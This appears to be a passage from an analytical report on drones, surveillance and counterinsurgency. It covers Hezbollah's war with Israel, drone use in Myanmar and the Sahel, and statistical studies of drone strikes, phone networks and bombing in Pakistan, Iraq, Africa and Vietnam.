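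Two of Hezbollah's countermeasures failed. Switching to simpler devices made it more vulnerable because it had to buy them from outside suppliers. Its bunkers hid its leaders from cameras but did not protect them once Israel knew where the bunkers were. Israel probably learned the locations, and who was inside, from agents and intercepted communications. It had spent most of the years since 2006 building up these sources, and drones helped it follow people and confirm what it had heard.

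Israel achieved one of the great successes of modern intelligence against Hezbollah less than a year after one of its worst failures, in Gaza, and it had the same technology both times. It had studied Hezbollah intensely and paid less attention to Hamas. Its access to people, supply chains and conversations mattered more than how well it could see the ground. AI may help a state exploit such access, but someone has to obtain it first.

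Hezbollah's fighters held out better than its leaders. When Israeli troops invaded in October 2024, small units in the border villages kept fighting with little direction and killed dozens of Israeli soldiers. But in November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that required it to leave the border area, even though it had promised to keep fighting until the war in Gaza ended. By then the fighting had killed about 4,000 people in Lebanon. Hezbollah hardly fired for the next 15 months, although Israel kept bombing its members. The group still existed, but by the stricter meaning of survival, which requires continued attacks, Israel came close to ending its armed resistance.

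### Southern Lebanon in 2026

The lull ended on 2 March 2026, when Hezbollah attacked Israel days after the American and Israeli war against Iran began. By the end of that month, Hezbollah had published its first video of a fibre-optic drone hitting an Israeli tank, Stracquadanio (2026) reports in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*. An expert close to Hezbollah told her that the drones cost $300 to $400 each and that the group makes them locally. She also reports that their pilots are much harder to locate than those of other drones, because there is no radio signal to trace.

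By late June, Hezbollah drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers, a third of Israel's deaths in Lebanon since March, according to *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat* (Diamond, 2026). The army put up hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting and gave soldiers shotguns, but a shotgun helps only a soldier who knows a drone is coming. In August, the drones still threatened Israeli troops after Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). By then Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 drone attacks since March, or about three a week. The countermeasures did fail, but they were the state's, used against the weaker side's drones.

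Hezbollah's drones did not protect it from surveillance. After one of them seriously wounded three soldiers in August, Israel killed a Radwan battalion commander in a command post where his family was also staying, and then a senior commander of another unit. Israel evidently still knew where some commanders were, but it had more difficulty taking ground. It bombed and shelled the Ali Taher hill every day for weeks while Hezbollah attacked its troops there with drones, according to PBS News' *Months after ceasefire, Israel and Hezbollah battle over a strategic hill* (2026). In September the Israeli army claimed control of the ridge, which had a Hezbollah command centre and tunnels underneath, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli escalation in south Lebanon leaves 27 dead in 3 days* (2026).

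Hezbollah seems to have learned from 2024. In November the Lebanese newspaper al-Modon reported that the group had reorganized its fighters into small cells and phased out the communication networks that Israel could intercept, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics, drone warfare ahead of potential Israeli incursion* (2026). Small cells limit the damage from any one leak. An informer in a cell of five can betray the other four, while a tapped network that connects a thousand fighters can expose all of them. But cells that seldom communicate cannot easily combine for a large attack, and the report describes a plan for slow attrition instead of massed forces.

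The extent of Hezbollah's recovery is uncertain. Ya Libnan's *Dozens of Hezbollah rockets and launchers struck in southern Lebanon* (2026) cites unnamed reports that the group has restored half its capabilities. Israel is preparing its positions for attacks by dozens or hundreds of drones, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against ‘Swarms of Hezbollah Drones’* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the alarm is genuine or meant to justify a new offensive.

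Hezbollah has survived and is attacking again, but it has lost open control of much of the border area to Israeli troops. It could still win slowly if Israel tires of staying. Israel left an earlier "security zone" in southern Lebanon in 2000, after losing about 250 soldiers in combat there over 15 years, or about 17 a year. Diamond's figures imply that about 36 soldiers died in Lebanon in less than four months of 2026, although many of them probably died in the open war before the mid-April ceasefire. For now the Israelis are staying, and their drones were still flying over Beirut at the end of November, according to *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (Arab News, 2026).

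## Drones in the civil wars of Myanmar and the Sahel

Most governments that face an armed revolt have less money than Israel and far more territory to watch. In recent years, their opponents have bought drones too. Myanmar's army lost much of the country to rebels who dropped bombs from converted farm drones, then won some of it back using the same kind of drone. Mali's army bought large Turkish drones but still lost the northern city of Kidal for nearly six months.

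### How Myanmar's rebels got drones first

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. New militias called People's Defence Forces formed across the country, often in partnership with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) divides the drone war into three phases: early adoption by the rebels, their territorial offensives, and the army's recovery.

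The new militias had hardly any guns or ammunition, while the army had about 350,000 personnel and faced no opposing air force. The militias began with roadside bombs. Within months they were also using Chinese crop-spraying drones, bought online and smuggled in from Thailand or China. The drones let them hit checkpoints and outposts they could not have approached on foot, and videos of the strikes attracted donations and imitators.

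*The war from the sky* (2025), by the global conflict monitor ACLED, dates the first reported rebel drone strike to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 strikes at over 600 places by July 2025. ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle, so the rebels must have carried out many more attacks than that.

Arnold considers drones critical to the uprising's survival in this phase. They were probably not the main reason it survived, since by his account roadside bombs caused most of the army's casualties and the militias had wide public support. The army also had few means of finding the militias, as it owned a small number of Chinese CH-3A surveillance drones and relied mostly on jets. By mid-2023, after two dry-season offensives had failed to break the uprising, the army had pulled back from some rural areas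 to fortified towns and the highways.

### Operation 1027

On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies, the Three Brotherhood Alliance, attacked in northern Shan State, on the Chinese border. They overran about 180 army bases within a few weeks, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. The army had spent decades fortifying the area's hills and towns, and the rebels had no jets and little artillery. Arnold reports that the alliance probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones during the campaign, often with many drones in the air at once. Other groups copied them. In the first eight months of 2024 the rebels took nearly a hundred towns, and by the end of that year they held more than 40 per cent of the country.

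Few recent wars support Orwell's rule about cheap weapons so well, but drones were not the only reason the alliance succeeded. It had prepared for months, and it used artillery captured at one base to attack the next. Its opponents were tired and short of soldiers. China could have stopped the operation by closing its border but let it go ahead, almost certainly because the army's local allies were protecting online scam centres that preyed on Chinese citizens.

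Success also made the rebels easier to find, because they now had towns to defend. Arnold argues that this shift from guerrilla war toward conventional war eventually helped the army by letting it concentrate its firepower.

### How the army recovered

In mid-2024 Myanmar's army bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train units to use them. It also acquired surveillance drones with thermal cameras. When Kachin rebels and their allies attacked the northern town of Bhamo that December, they quickly took the airport, but ACLED found in interviews that drones able to see in the dark then slowed their advance dramatically. An ACLED analyst told the BBC that the army's air strikes had become more accurate, possibly because drones were guiding them.

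The army also installed jammers across its bases. These block four frequency channels, while most rebel drones can use only three. The best jammers reach about 1,000 metres, so each protects about 3 km². A few can shield a base, but covering all of Myanmar would take more than 200,000. One small rebel group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. The rebels had not adopted fibre-optic drones by the end of 2025, although these were already common in Ukraine.

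China weakened the rebels' drone fleet by restricting the flow of drones and parts across the border from November 2024, at the army's request. The price of a farm drone suitable for combat more than doubled, from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250 in 2025. In late February 2026, Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributed 40 recent drone strikes to the army and only 12 to the People's Defence Forces.

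The town of Kyaukme lies on the main road from the Chinese border to Mandalay. In 2024 the rebels needed several months of hard fighting to capture it. In October 2025 the army took it back in three weeks, after daily air strikes had flattened large parts of the town.

Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army. It began conscription in February 2024, and more than 60,000 recruits had joined by the time Kyaukme fell. China pressed the rebels' main supplier of ammunition to stop selling to them. It also pressured one member of the Brotherhood Alliance into accepting a ceasefire and giving up Lashio, the largest prize of the campaign, without a battle. The BBC attributes the army's successes in northern Shan State primarily to Chinese backing. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how many towns the army would have retaken without drones.

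The Myanmar army did not win everywhere it used drones. In Rakhine State, in the west, the Arakan Army faced the same jets, drones and conscripts as armed groups elsewhere in the country, but it had not agreed to a ceasefire and did not depend on the Chinese border. In October 2025 it held most of the state and was pushing the army back in places. The comparison is rough, because the army was also concentrating its forces elsewhere, on trade routes and towns where it wanted to hold an election.

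### Towns and countryside

Arnold found that drones helped the army retake towns but were less useful outside them. Their value for pacifying large rural areas "remains open to question", he writes, because fighters who left a town could regroup, return to guerrilla tactics and attack supplies on the highways. He expects the army will still need soldiers on the ground to recover and hold what it has lost.

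At the end of 2025, rebels still held about 38 per cent of Myanmar, or at least 256,000 km², according to ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026). The army had retaken 15 towns and 26 bases, but the rebels still held 87 towns and at least 150 captured bases.

The army's position improved further in 2026. By July it had recaptured about 27 towns and reopened important trade roads, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026), but it had not yet restored its administration in those areas. The rebels were moving from large coordinated offensives to defensive guerrilla warfare. ACLED expected the army to keep the upper hand without winning a decisive victory, partly because so many young people were leaving the country to avoid conscription. In the Associated Press's *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war*, Morgan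 Michaels, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, expected the broad resistance movement to "peter out" but thought some armed resistance would continue until there was a negotiated settlement.

The war remained mixed in the autumn. In September the Arakan Army used electronic warfare to bring down drones flying food and ammunition to a besieged military base in the Magway region, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. DVB's *Military counteroffensive targets Magway-Chin corridor to choke off supply routes* (2026) reported in early November that the military had begun a counteroffensive against rebel supply routes between Magway and Chin State. Three weeks later Kachin rebels captured an outpost and cut one of the military's supply routes, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost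 in northern Shan State* (2026).

Rebels say the army also started using FPV drones near the Thai border in November, after it had lost many infantrymen and Thailand had complained about stray artillery shells (Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026)). If so, the army had diplomatic as well as military reasons to want precise weapons there.

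Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, the three regions with the most political violence in both late 2025 and early 2026, include much of Myanmar's central plain. The plain is flatter and more open than the borderlands and had little modern history of insurgency, yet local militias have kept fighting there for five years. Flat ground makes people easier to see, but fighters there look like the villagers around them and are no easier to identify.

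Myanmar's army has often not tried to tell fighters from civilians. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 army drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, at least 158 (83 per cent) of them civilians. That percentage leaves out strikes during battles, which presumably killed more fighters. Soldiers have also burned more than 100,000 homes since the coup, and the war has displaced over 3.5 million people. Bombing schools, clinics and markets makes it harder for rebels to run the areas they hold, so air power can weaken their control even where no ground troops arrive.

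### Mali's Turkish drones

Myanmar's drones were mostly small. African governments, few of which have much of an air force, have put more hope in MALE drones such as the TB2. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025), in *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, asked whether these drones have changed the balance between African governments and rebels. They concluded that a state gains a clear strategic advantage only under three conditions:

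1. Its opponent has no comparable drones and no means of shooting them down.
2. The opponent fights in the open.
3. The terrain offers few places to hide.

Open fighting matters because a column of armed pickup trucks in the desert identifies itself.

Mali met the first condition for years. Since 2012 its army has fought northern separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), and several jihadist groups, most prominently the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM. Mali received its first TB2 drones in late 2022 and had at least eight by the time of the study, or seventeen by some counts. The rebels had only small commercial drones. But they seldom fought in the open, and only the north of the country is mostly bare desert.

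The army carried out 21 drone strikes in the year to September 2023 and 48 in the following year. Casualties nearly doubled to 318, of whom 60 per cent were reportedly civilians. An average strike in the second year therefore hit between six and seven people, about four of them civilians. The strikes that year hit roughly 130 fighters in total, or about eleven a month across several groups. Reports from remote areas are unreliable because armies tend to describe the victims as terrorists, while rebels tend to describe them as villagers. But even if every casualty had been a fighter, the total would have been under 30 a month.

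Three-quarters of the strikes were in the north, most of them in the Kidal region, where the separatists are strongest. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that the government focused there partly because Malian nationalists see separatism as a threat to the country's existence. In central Mali, where trees and villages provide more cover, the army used its drones sparingly. After two years it had announced only one successful strike on a high-value target, a Tuareg leader.

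The small number of aircraft explains much of this. A TB2 cannot watch 100 km² at once, as a Reaper with Gorgon Stare can. Even if it could, all seventeen TB2s flying at the same time would have covered 0.14 per cent of Mali. A TB2 also has to stay within about 150 km of its ground station, so one station can serve at most about 6 per cent of the country.

Kurtz and colleagues found little evidence that drones had substantially changed the balance of military power. They thought the drones had set back the separatists' territorial ambitions and probably frightened their fighters. In March 2025, it was unclear whether the separatists would adapt as well as the jihadists had. The jihadists had tried to govern towns in 2012, lost them to a French intervention, and then spread through the countryside as guerrillas. France killed many of their commanders over the following years, but the jihadists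 easily replaced them.

### Columns in the open in Chad and Tigray

Chad comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its rebels have no foothold inside the country, so they must drive towards the capital from bases abroad, in some cases across more than 1,000 km of desert. They reached the capital in 2006 and 2008. In 2019 French warplanes destroyed much of a rebel column on its way south. Chad bought Turkish drones in 2023 and decided in late 2024 to end the French military presence, which suggests that its government trusted the drones to replace French warplanes against rebel columns.

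Kurtz and colleagues expect the largest effect of drones to be deterring rebels from attacking at all. This effect is difficult to measure. For example, the main rebel group in Libya scattered soon after Chad bombed its bases in 2023, but a Libyan warlord was also attacking and arresting its members at the time.

The war in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray is a more direct example. In 2021 the Tigray Defence Forces marched south towards the capital, Addis Ababa, and the government attacked them with newly bought foreign drones. Kurtz and colleagues write that the drones may have turned the war in the government's favour, mainly because the Tigrayans were fighting as a conventional army. Their troops were easy to spot crossing fairly flat country, and their supply lines had become too long. The Tigrayans retreated, and in December the government ordered its army to halt at Tigray's border.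 Kurtz and colleagues believe that drone attacks would have failed against guerrillas in Tigray's mountains.

That belief is plausible, but the war did not test it well. When fighting resumed in 2022, Ethiopian and Eritrean troops invaded Tigray and captured several towns despite the mountains, and Tigray's leaders agreed that November to disarm. By then the region had been under blockade for much of two years, and the invasion relied on very large numbers of infantry as well as drones.

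### The offensive of April 2026

On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the separatist FLA attacked across Mali at the same time. Global Initiative's *Coordinated attacks in Mali shift territorial control and realign illicit economies* (2026) lists targets from Kidal and Gao in the north to the capital, Bamako, in the south. A suicide car bomb killed the defence minister at his home. Long War Journal (2026) called the offensive the largest of its kind in Mali since 2012. The army and Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports it, largely repelled the attacks around Bamako, but the FLA announced that it had retaken Kidal. The Russians left the city the next day under an agreement with the FLA.

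Kidal fell even though the army had better drones than its opponents, the terrain was open and the attackers had to come out and fight. Kurtz and colleagues had written that "drones can prevent large columns from advancing on a major city". One reason this did not happen at Kidal is that nobody seems to have noticed the preparations. Al Majalla's *Russia mulls Mali strategy after failed coup attempt* describes an intelligence failure that allowed the rebels to build up their forces. Africa Corps said that 10,000 to 12,000 militants took part across the country. It had a motive to exaggerate, but even a few thousand would have been hard to hide from regular aerial surveillance.

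The city's defenders may also have been unwilling to fight for it, and drones could not make up for a garrison that preferred to negotiate a withdrawal. Russian forces in Mali were also fighting less often. ACLED figures in Just Security show them taking part in 537 battles in 2024 but only 402 the next year, and the war in Ukraine was drawing men away.

When Kidal fell, the retreating forces abandoned ground-control equipment for Turkish drones there, according to Janes. Kidal is about 285 km from the base at Gao, well beyond a TB2's usual control range, so the loss probably left a large part of the north harder to watch. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reported that in September JNIM hit a drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali, with one-way attack drones. Within the same 24 hours, JNIM also attacked a post on the edge of Bamako.

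The army and Africa Corps retook Kidal from the separatists on 6 October, but a month later they had advanced no further in the region, according to a Radio France Internationale report in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). The army says it put more than 4,880 fighters out of action and destroyed 162 bases between May and 20 October (Journal du Mali's *Situation sécuritaire*). If that count and Africa Corps's estimate of the size of the offensive were both right, the rebels would have lost at least two-fifths of their attacking force in six months. Their attacks in September make this hard to believe, unless they were also recruiting very quickly.

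### How drones spread to the rebels

In JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to ACLED data first published in the Reuters report *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Including attacks by the FLA and its predecessors brings the total to 235 across four West African countries. JNIM averaged about five attacks a month, compared with about 50 a month by Myanmar's rebels up to mid-2025, so the drone war in the Sahel is still much smaller, though it is growing.

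Foreigners helped armed groups in the Sahel learn to use drones. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained members of the movement in 2023, in a 30-day course outside Mali. About ten months later, its drone unit attacked Malian and Russian troops with one-way drones for the first time. Ukraine is at war with Russia and so has a clear motive, but its foreign ministry firmly rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Reuters could not establish who gave the training or whether any of it reached JNIM. UN experts reported that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its branches in the region.

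Rebels elsewhere in Africa are starting to use drones too. In October 2026 Ethiopian rebels reportedly used them in an attack on Addis Ababa, the capital, which government drones had helped protect from Tigrayan forces in 2021.

Corey-Boulet and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that cheap drones have robbed governments in the Sahel of their air superiority. A quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars cannot reach a TB2 at its normal height, and the rebels cannot watch an area for twenty hours. But they can attack the runway, fuel and crews that a TB2 depends on. Such attacks may do more damage to a state with eight large drones than to one with thousands of small ones.

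### When drones favour the state

The table sets these wars against the three conditions.

| Case | State had better drones or defences | Rebels fought in the open | Open terrain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrayan advance, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | State turned back the advance |
| Myanmar's towns, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Mixed | State retook some towns |
| Myanmar's countryside, 2025–26 | Yes | Rarely | Mixed | Guerrilla war continued |
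| Mali to early 2026 | Yes | Rarely | In the north | Rebels survived |
| Kidal, April 2026 | Yes, but few | Yes | Yes | Rebels took the city |

Whether rebels fight in the open seems to matter most. Myanmar's army, with the same drones, did well against rebels defending towns but much less well against those who had gone back to the villages. Terrain matters less if fighters can hide among civilians. Better equipment helps only if the state has enough of it and looks in the right place, as Kidal shows. The advantage can also be temporary, because an outside power can supply the other side. In Sudan's civil war, foreign sponsors have armed both the army and its paramilitary rival, and both now fly large drones.

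Rebels can return to guerrilla war, and those who do usually survive, but they give up the towns, roads and border crossings that funded their campaign. They also give up the usual route to a military victory.

None of these governments had persistent coverage. Myanmar's army bought 3,000 farm drones in 2024. If each had been as good as the surveillance drone in the earlier estimate for Myanmar, and a third had been flying at any time, they would have passed over each point about once every 19 hours. But a farm drone can stay up for only a fraction of an hour.

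China could afford a drone fleet that watched all of Myanmar, and it has already supplied most of the army's small drones. Arnold doubts that China is aiming for outright victory. He thinks it mainly wants to push the fighting away from its pipelines, mines and trade routes, and it has long tolerated an unstable neighbour when those are safe. If he is right, China has little reason to pay for drones across the whole country.

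## Statistical studies of insurgency

Too much changed at once in Myanmar's war to isolate the effect of drones. Statisticians try to measure the effect of a single change, such as a drone strike or a new phone mast, by comparing many similar places or weeks with and without it. Much of this research draws on a theory about when civilians tell an army what they know.

### Kalyvas on information and control

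In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas treats irregular war as a problem of information, as *Small Wars, Big Data* later did. He argues that whether people inform on the fighters among them depends less on their sympathies than on who can protect or punish them. If rebels can return to a village at night, they can kill anyone who named them to the army that day. People therefore mostly inform for whichever side controls the place where they live.

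Kalyvas divides territory into five zones, from full government control in zone 1 to full rebel control in zone 5. In zone 2 some rebels remain but the government can protect informers, so he expects it to arrest or kill selectively. In zone 3 the sides are evenly matched and informing is too dangerous. In zone 5 the government gets no tips, so if it attacks at all, it attacks indiscriminately. Such attacks tend to help the rebels, because staying out of the war no longer keeps civilians safe and the rebels can at least offer some protection. Kalyvas tested the theory on killings in the Argolid, in southern Greece, during the German occupation, and most villages fitted the pattern.

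Sensors might break this link between territory and information by letting a state find rebels in zone 5 without holding the village or persuading anyone to talk. But the state would also have to tell who the rebels were, which recognition software has trouble doing.

### US drone strikes in Pakistan

Pakistan's tribal areas, on the Afghan border, were a good place to test this. The Pakistani state had little presence there, the United States had no open military presence, and Taliban groups and al-Qaeda used the region as a sanctuary. From 2008, American drones struck them often.

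Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, studied the region's seven districts, called agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011. Terrorism had already begun to rise before the drone campaign expanded, so a simple comparison would make the strikes look like the cause. They used a model that allows for this:

attacks = agency's usual level + week's usual level + b × strikes + chance

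The agency's usual level accounts for lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain, and the week's usual level accounts for events that affect every agency at once, such as a religious festival. The remaining term, b, is the change in attacks associated with each strike. It measures the effect of a strike only if the exact week of the strike is close to random. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that it was, because cloud, a shortage of drones or officials' work schedules could delay a strike.

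An agency averaged 0.88 attacks on civilians a week, but 0.68 in a week with a drone strike, or 23 per cent fewer. The average number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73, a drop of 38 per cent, though Johnston and Sarbahi think the 38 per cent estimate is probably too high. They found no firm evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike, and they describe it as tactical rather than strategic.

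The total effect is small, a reduction in attacks of about 3 per cent. The data include about 265 strikes, and if each prevented 0.2 attacks, together they would have prevented about 53 in a period when the seven agencies suffered more than 1,500.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, found a much larger effect. They used details of cooperation between the two governments to work out where and when the drone programme operated, and measured monthly violence there. Before the programme, the area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They estimate that the programme reduced these monthly figures by 9 to 13 attacks (43 to 62 per cent) and 51 to 86 casualties.

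The strikes did too little damage to explain such a fall. Mir and Moore conclude that fear caused much of it. Militants who thought a drone might be overhead moved less, communicated less and trusted each other less.

Fear could also explain why the two estimates differ so much. If militants stay indoors every week in case a drone is watching, attacks fall in weeks with and without strikes, and Johnston and Sarbahi's comparison misses most of the effect. Mir and Moore's comparison includes it, but is more likely to be distorted by other changes over those years, such as the Pakistani army's offensives and its truces with some of the groups. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates.

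Weather also complicates the smaller estimate. Johnston and Sarbahi mention a letter in which Osama bin Laden advised his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. Drones also find targets more easily on clear days. A clear week might therefore have had fewer attacks even without strikes, and some of the apparent effect of strikes could be an effect of surveillance.

### Evidence that the strikes backfired

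Other research on the same campaign had less favourable results. Mahmood and Jetter (2019) used wind to isolate the effect of 420 drone strikes between 2006 and 2016 on terrorism. Strong wind makes drones harder to fly but should have little direct influence on terrorism, so a change in attacks after calm days probably comes from the strikes. They estimated that drone strikes caused 16 per cent of terrorist attacks in Pakistan.

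The findings may conflict partly because the studies cover different areas. Mahmood and Jetter looked at all of Pakistan, while Johnston and Sarbahi looked at the tribal areas and their surroundings. *The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) argues that strikes encourage militants to move their operations into cities. Johnston and Sarbahi found no displacement, but they tested for it only within 150 km of the agency a drone had struck. Karachi, the country's largest city, is more than 900 km from Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place. Drones could therefore have made the tribal areas safer and Karachi more dangerous.

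The effect of killing a leader also seems to change over time. In Johnston and Sarbahi's data, attacks fell further in weeks when a strike killed a senior militant. Over the following months, however, groups whose leader had died in a strike carried out more attacks than groups whose leader had survived one, probably because new leaders had trouble controlling their men. The difference was 48 to 70 per cent in three of the first six months.

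Cross-country results tend to favour the view that armed drones reduce terrorism. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) studied 18 countries and found significantly less terrorism where governments had armed drone programmes. But governments choose when to start such programmes and may improve their police and intelligence services at the same time, which could also reduce terrorism. *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (Jaeger and Siddique, 2011) found that strikes had no significant effect on terrorist violence in Afghanistan, where drones were one part of a much larger war.

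Strikes also drive civilians away. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12 billion phone records from Yemen, covering 74 American strikes between 2010 and 2012. About 4,500 phone users, or 61 per strike, left the area for at least a day, and roughly a quarter of them stayed away for more than a month. People fled even when a strike had killed no civilians. This matters for Kalyvas's theory because people who have left can no longer tell anyone what is happening in their village. The study also shows that a single phone company's records were enough to follow nearly half of Yemen's adults, without names, more than a decade ago and without using a drone.

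### How far drones replaced informers

Johnston and Sarbahi say their findings challenge Kalyvas, because the United States killed dozens of senior militants through selective attacks in territory the militants controlled.

The challenge only partly succeeds, because the strikes reportedly relied on networks of local informers as well as on cameras and phone tracking. The militants evidently believed that informers were involved, since they hunted down people they suspected of spying. Drones may therefore have made informers more useful rather than unnecessary. A tip about a house in North Waziristan had little military value when no soldier could get there, but it became valuable once a drone could watch the house and fire a missile at it. If drones did make informers more useful, the campaign is better evidence for the Response premise than for the Recognition premise.

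### Mobile phones in Iraq and Africa

Researchers can also measure the value of information by studying phone networks. Phones help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but they also let civilians report insurgents privately and let the state intercept calls, so only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) matched data on Iraq's phone masts with records of violence from 2004 to 2009. It compared violence in the same area before and after a mast started working, because phone companies may have preferred to build in safer places, which would make comparing areas with and without coverage misleading. It also checked whether the change differed for masts that only added capacity where phones already worked. Bomb attacks dropped around masts that brought substantial new coverage but not around the others. New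 coverage reduced violence by about 40 per cent of its average level in those areas. A mast cost between $50,000 and $200,000, far less than a single large drone.

This supports the idea that information limits what insurgents can do, but it does not show that machines can supply that information. Shapiro and Weidmann could not measure how much of the effect came from intercepts and how much from tips, because the military keeps both kinds of data secret. American forces did use phone tracking to find some senior insurgents, but they also set up a telephone tip line with an advertising budget of nearly $10 million. If most of the benefit came from tips, phones helped mainly by making it safer for neighbours to inform on insurgents, as Kalyvas's theory would predict.

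*Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) reports that phones had the opposite effect in Africa. The study divided the continent into squares 55 km across and found that new phone coverage raised a square's chance of having a recorded violent event the next year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. That may be a large relative increase, since most squares have no armed conflict in a given year.

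Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that better reporting explains some of this. Journalists hear about a killing sooner if the town has phones, so violence can seem to rise when a phone mast goes up. They calculate that this bias would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole result, but they think the real effect is probably much smaller than the estimate.

The difference between Iraq and Africa could also be real. In Iraq, a caller's tip could reach an army with helicopters, interpreters and thousands of soldiers nearby. Many African governments had no comparable force to send, so phones helped rebels organise without adding much risk. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute differences between wars to these two competing effects. Insurgents seem to have understood which effect was stronger where they were. Those in Iraq threatened phone companies that were slow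 to put up masts, while the Taliban forced companies in Afghanistan to switch off their masts at night so that villagers could not call in tips.

### Bombing in Vietnam

The United States had an early form of automated targeting in Vietnam. Every month officials answered questions about the security of thousands of hamlets, and a computer combined the answers into a score. Dell and Querubin (2016), in *Bombing the Way to State-Building?*, found that the algorithm rounded a continuous score to a grade, and that planners who used the grades sent more air strikes to hamlets with lower ones.

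The rounding created a natural experiment. A hamlet with a score of 2.49 was rounded down to 2 and one with 2.51 was rounded up to 3, although they were almost equally secure. If the first hamlet received more bombs and did worse, the bombs were very likely the reason. In the final version of the study, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin report that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and made people less likely to take part in non-communist civic groups.

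They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army on one side relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines on the other put more effort into security and services in the villages. The Army's approach probably led to more insurgent attacks and worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding, because the Army and the Marines differed in more than their use of firepower.

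Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tested Kalyvas's theory more directly by measuring who controlled each hamlet before and after bombing. They matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and also used other statistical methods to rule out the possibility that the Americans had simply bombed places where the insurgents were already winning. With each method, they found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

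Vietnam shows the limits of scoring systems as well as of bombing. The computer rated places rather than people, so even a perfectly accurate score could not have shown a pilot which house in a hamlet held a guerrilla.

### Air strikes and armoured vehicles

Jason Lyall's *Bombing to Lose?* (2014) found that air strikes still backfired in Afghanistan, even though bombs had become much more accurate since Vietnam. Lyall, a political scientist, used US Air Force records from 2006 to 2011, covering about 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force", in which aircraft fly low over an area without bombing it. He compared each location with similar ones that had no air strike. Insurgent attacks rose after a strike and stayed higher for at least 90 days. The increase was similar whether or not the strike had killed civilians. Lyall thinks the Taliban attacked to show that the strike had not beaten them.

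His results for drones were less clear. Johnston and Sarbahi point out that the effect of drone strikes alone was statistically insignificant in five of six models. They also note that he counted attacks on foreign troops, whereas they counted attacks on civilians. Militants in Pakistan's tribal areas who wanted to prove themselves after a strike had no American patrols to attack.

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied technology over a much longer period, using data on 286 insurgencies since 1800. States won about 81 per cent of those before the end of the First World War and about 40 per cent of later ones. They attribute much of the decline to motor vehicles. A nineteenth-century army got food and fodder from the villages it passed through, so its soldiers had to deal with residents. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from a base, so its soldiers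 have less contact with residents and, despite their greater firepower, are less able to identify insurgents. In the data, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose.

Among other changes after 1918, nationalism spread and foreign states became more willing to arm rebels. Lyall and Wilson controlled for outside support and for whether the state was an occupier, but no model can fully separate the effects of mechanization from two centuries of political change. Their argument could imply that drones would either hurt or help an army fighting rebels. An army that watches from the air meets even fewer villagers than one in armoured vehicles, but it may no longer need to meet them if its sensors work well enough.

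### Why the findings conflict

The table groups the main findings by what the researchers measured.

| Study | What changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi, Pakistan | Drone strikes | Attacks on civilians that week | Fell |
| Mir and Moore, Pakistan | Drone programme | Insurgent attacks per month | Fell |
| Shapiro and Weidmann, Iraq | Phone coverage | Insurgent attacks | Fell |
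| Pierskalla and Hollenbach, Africa | Phone coverage | Chance of a violent event | Rose |
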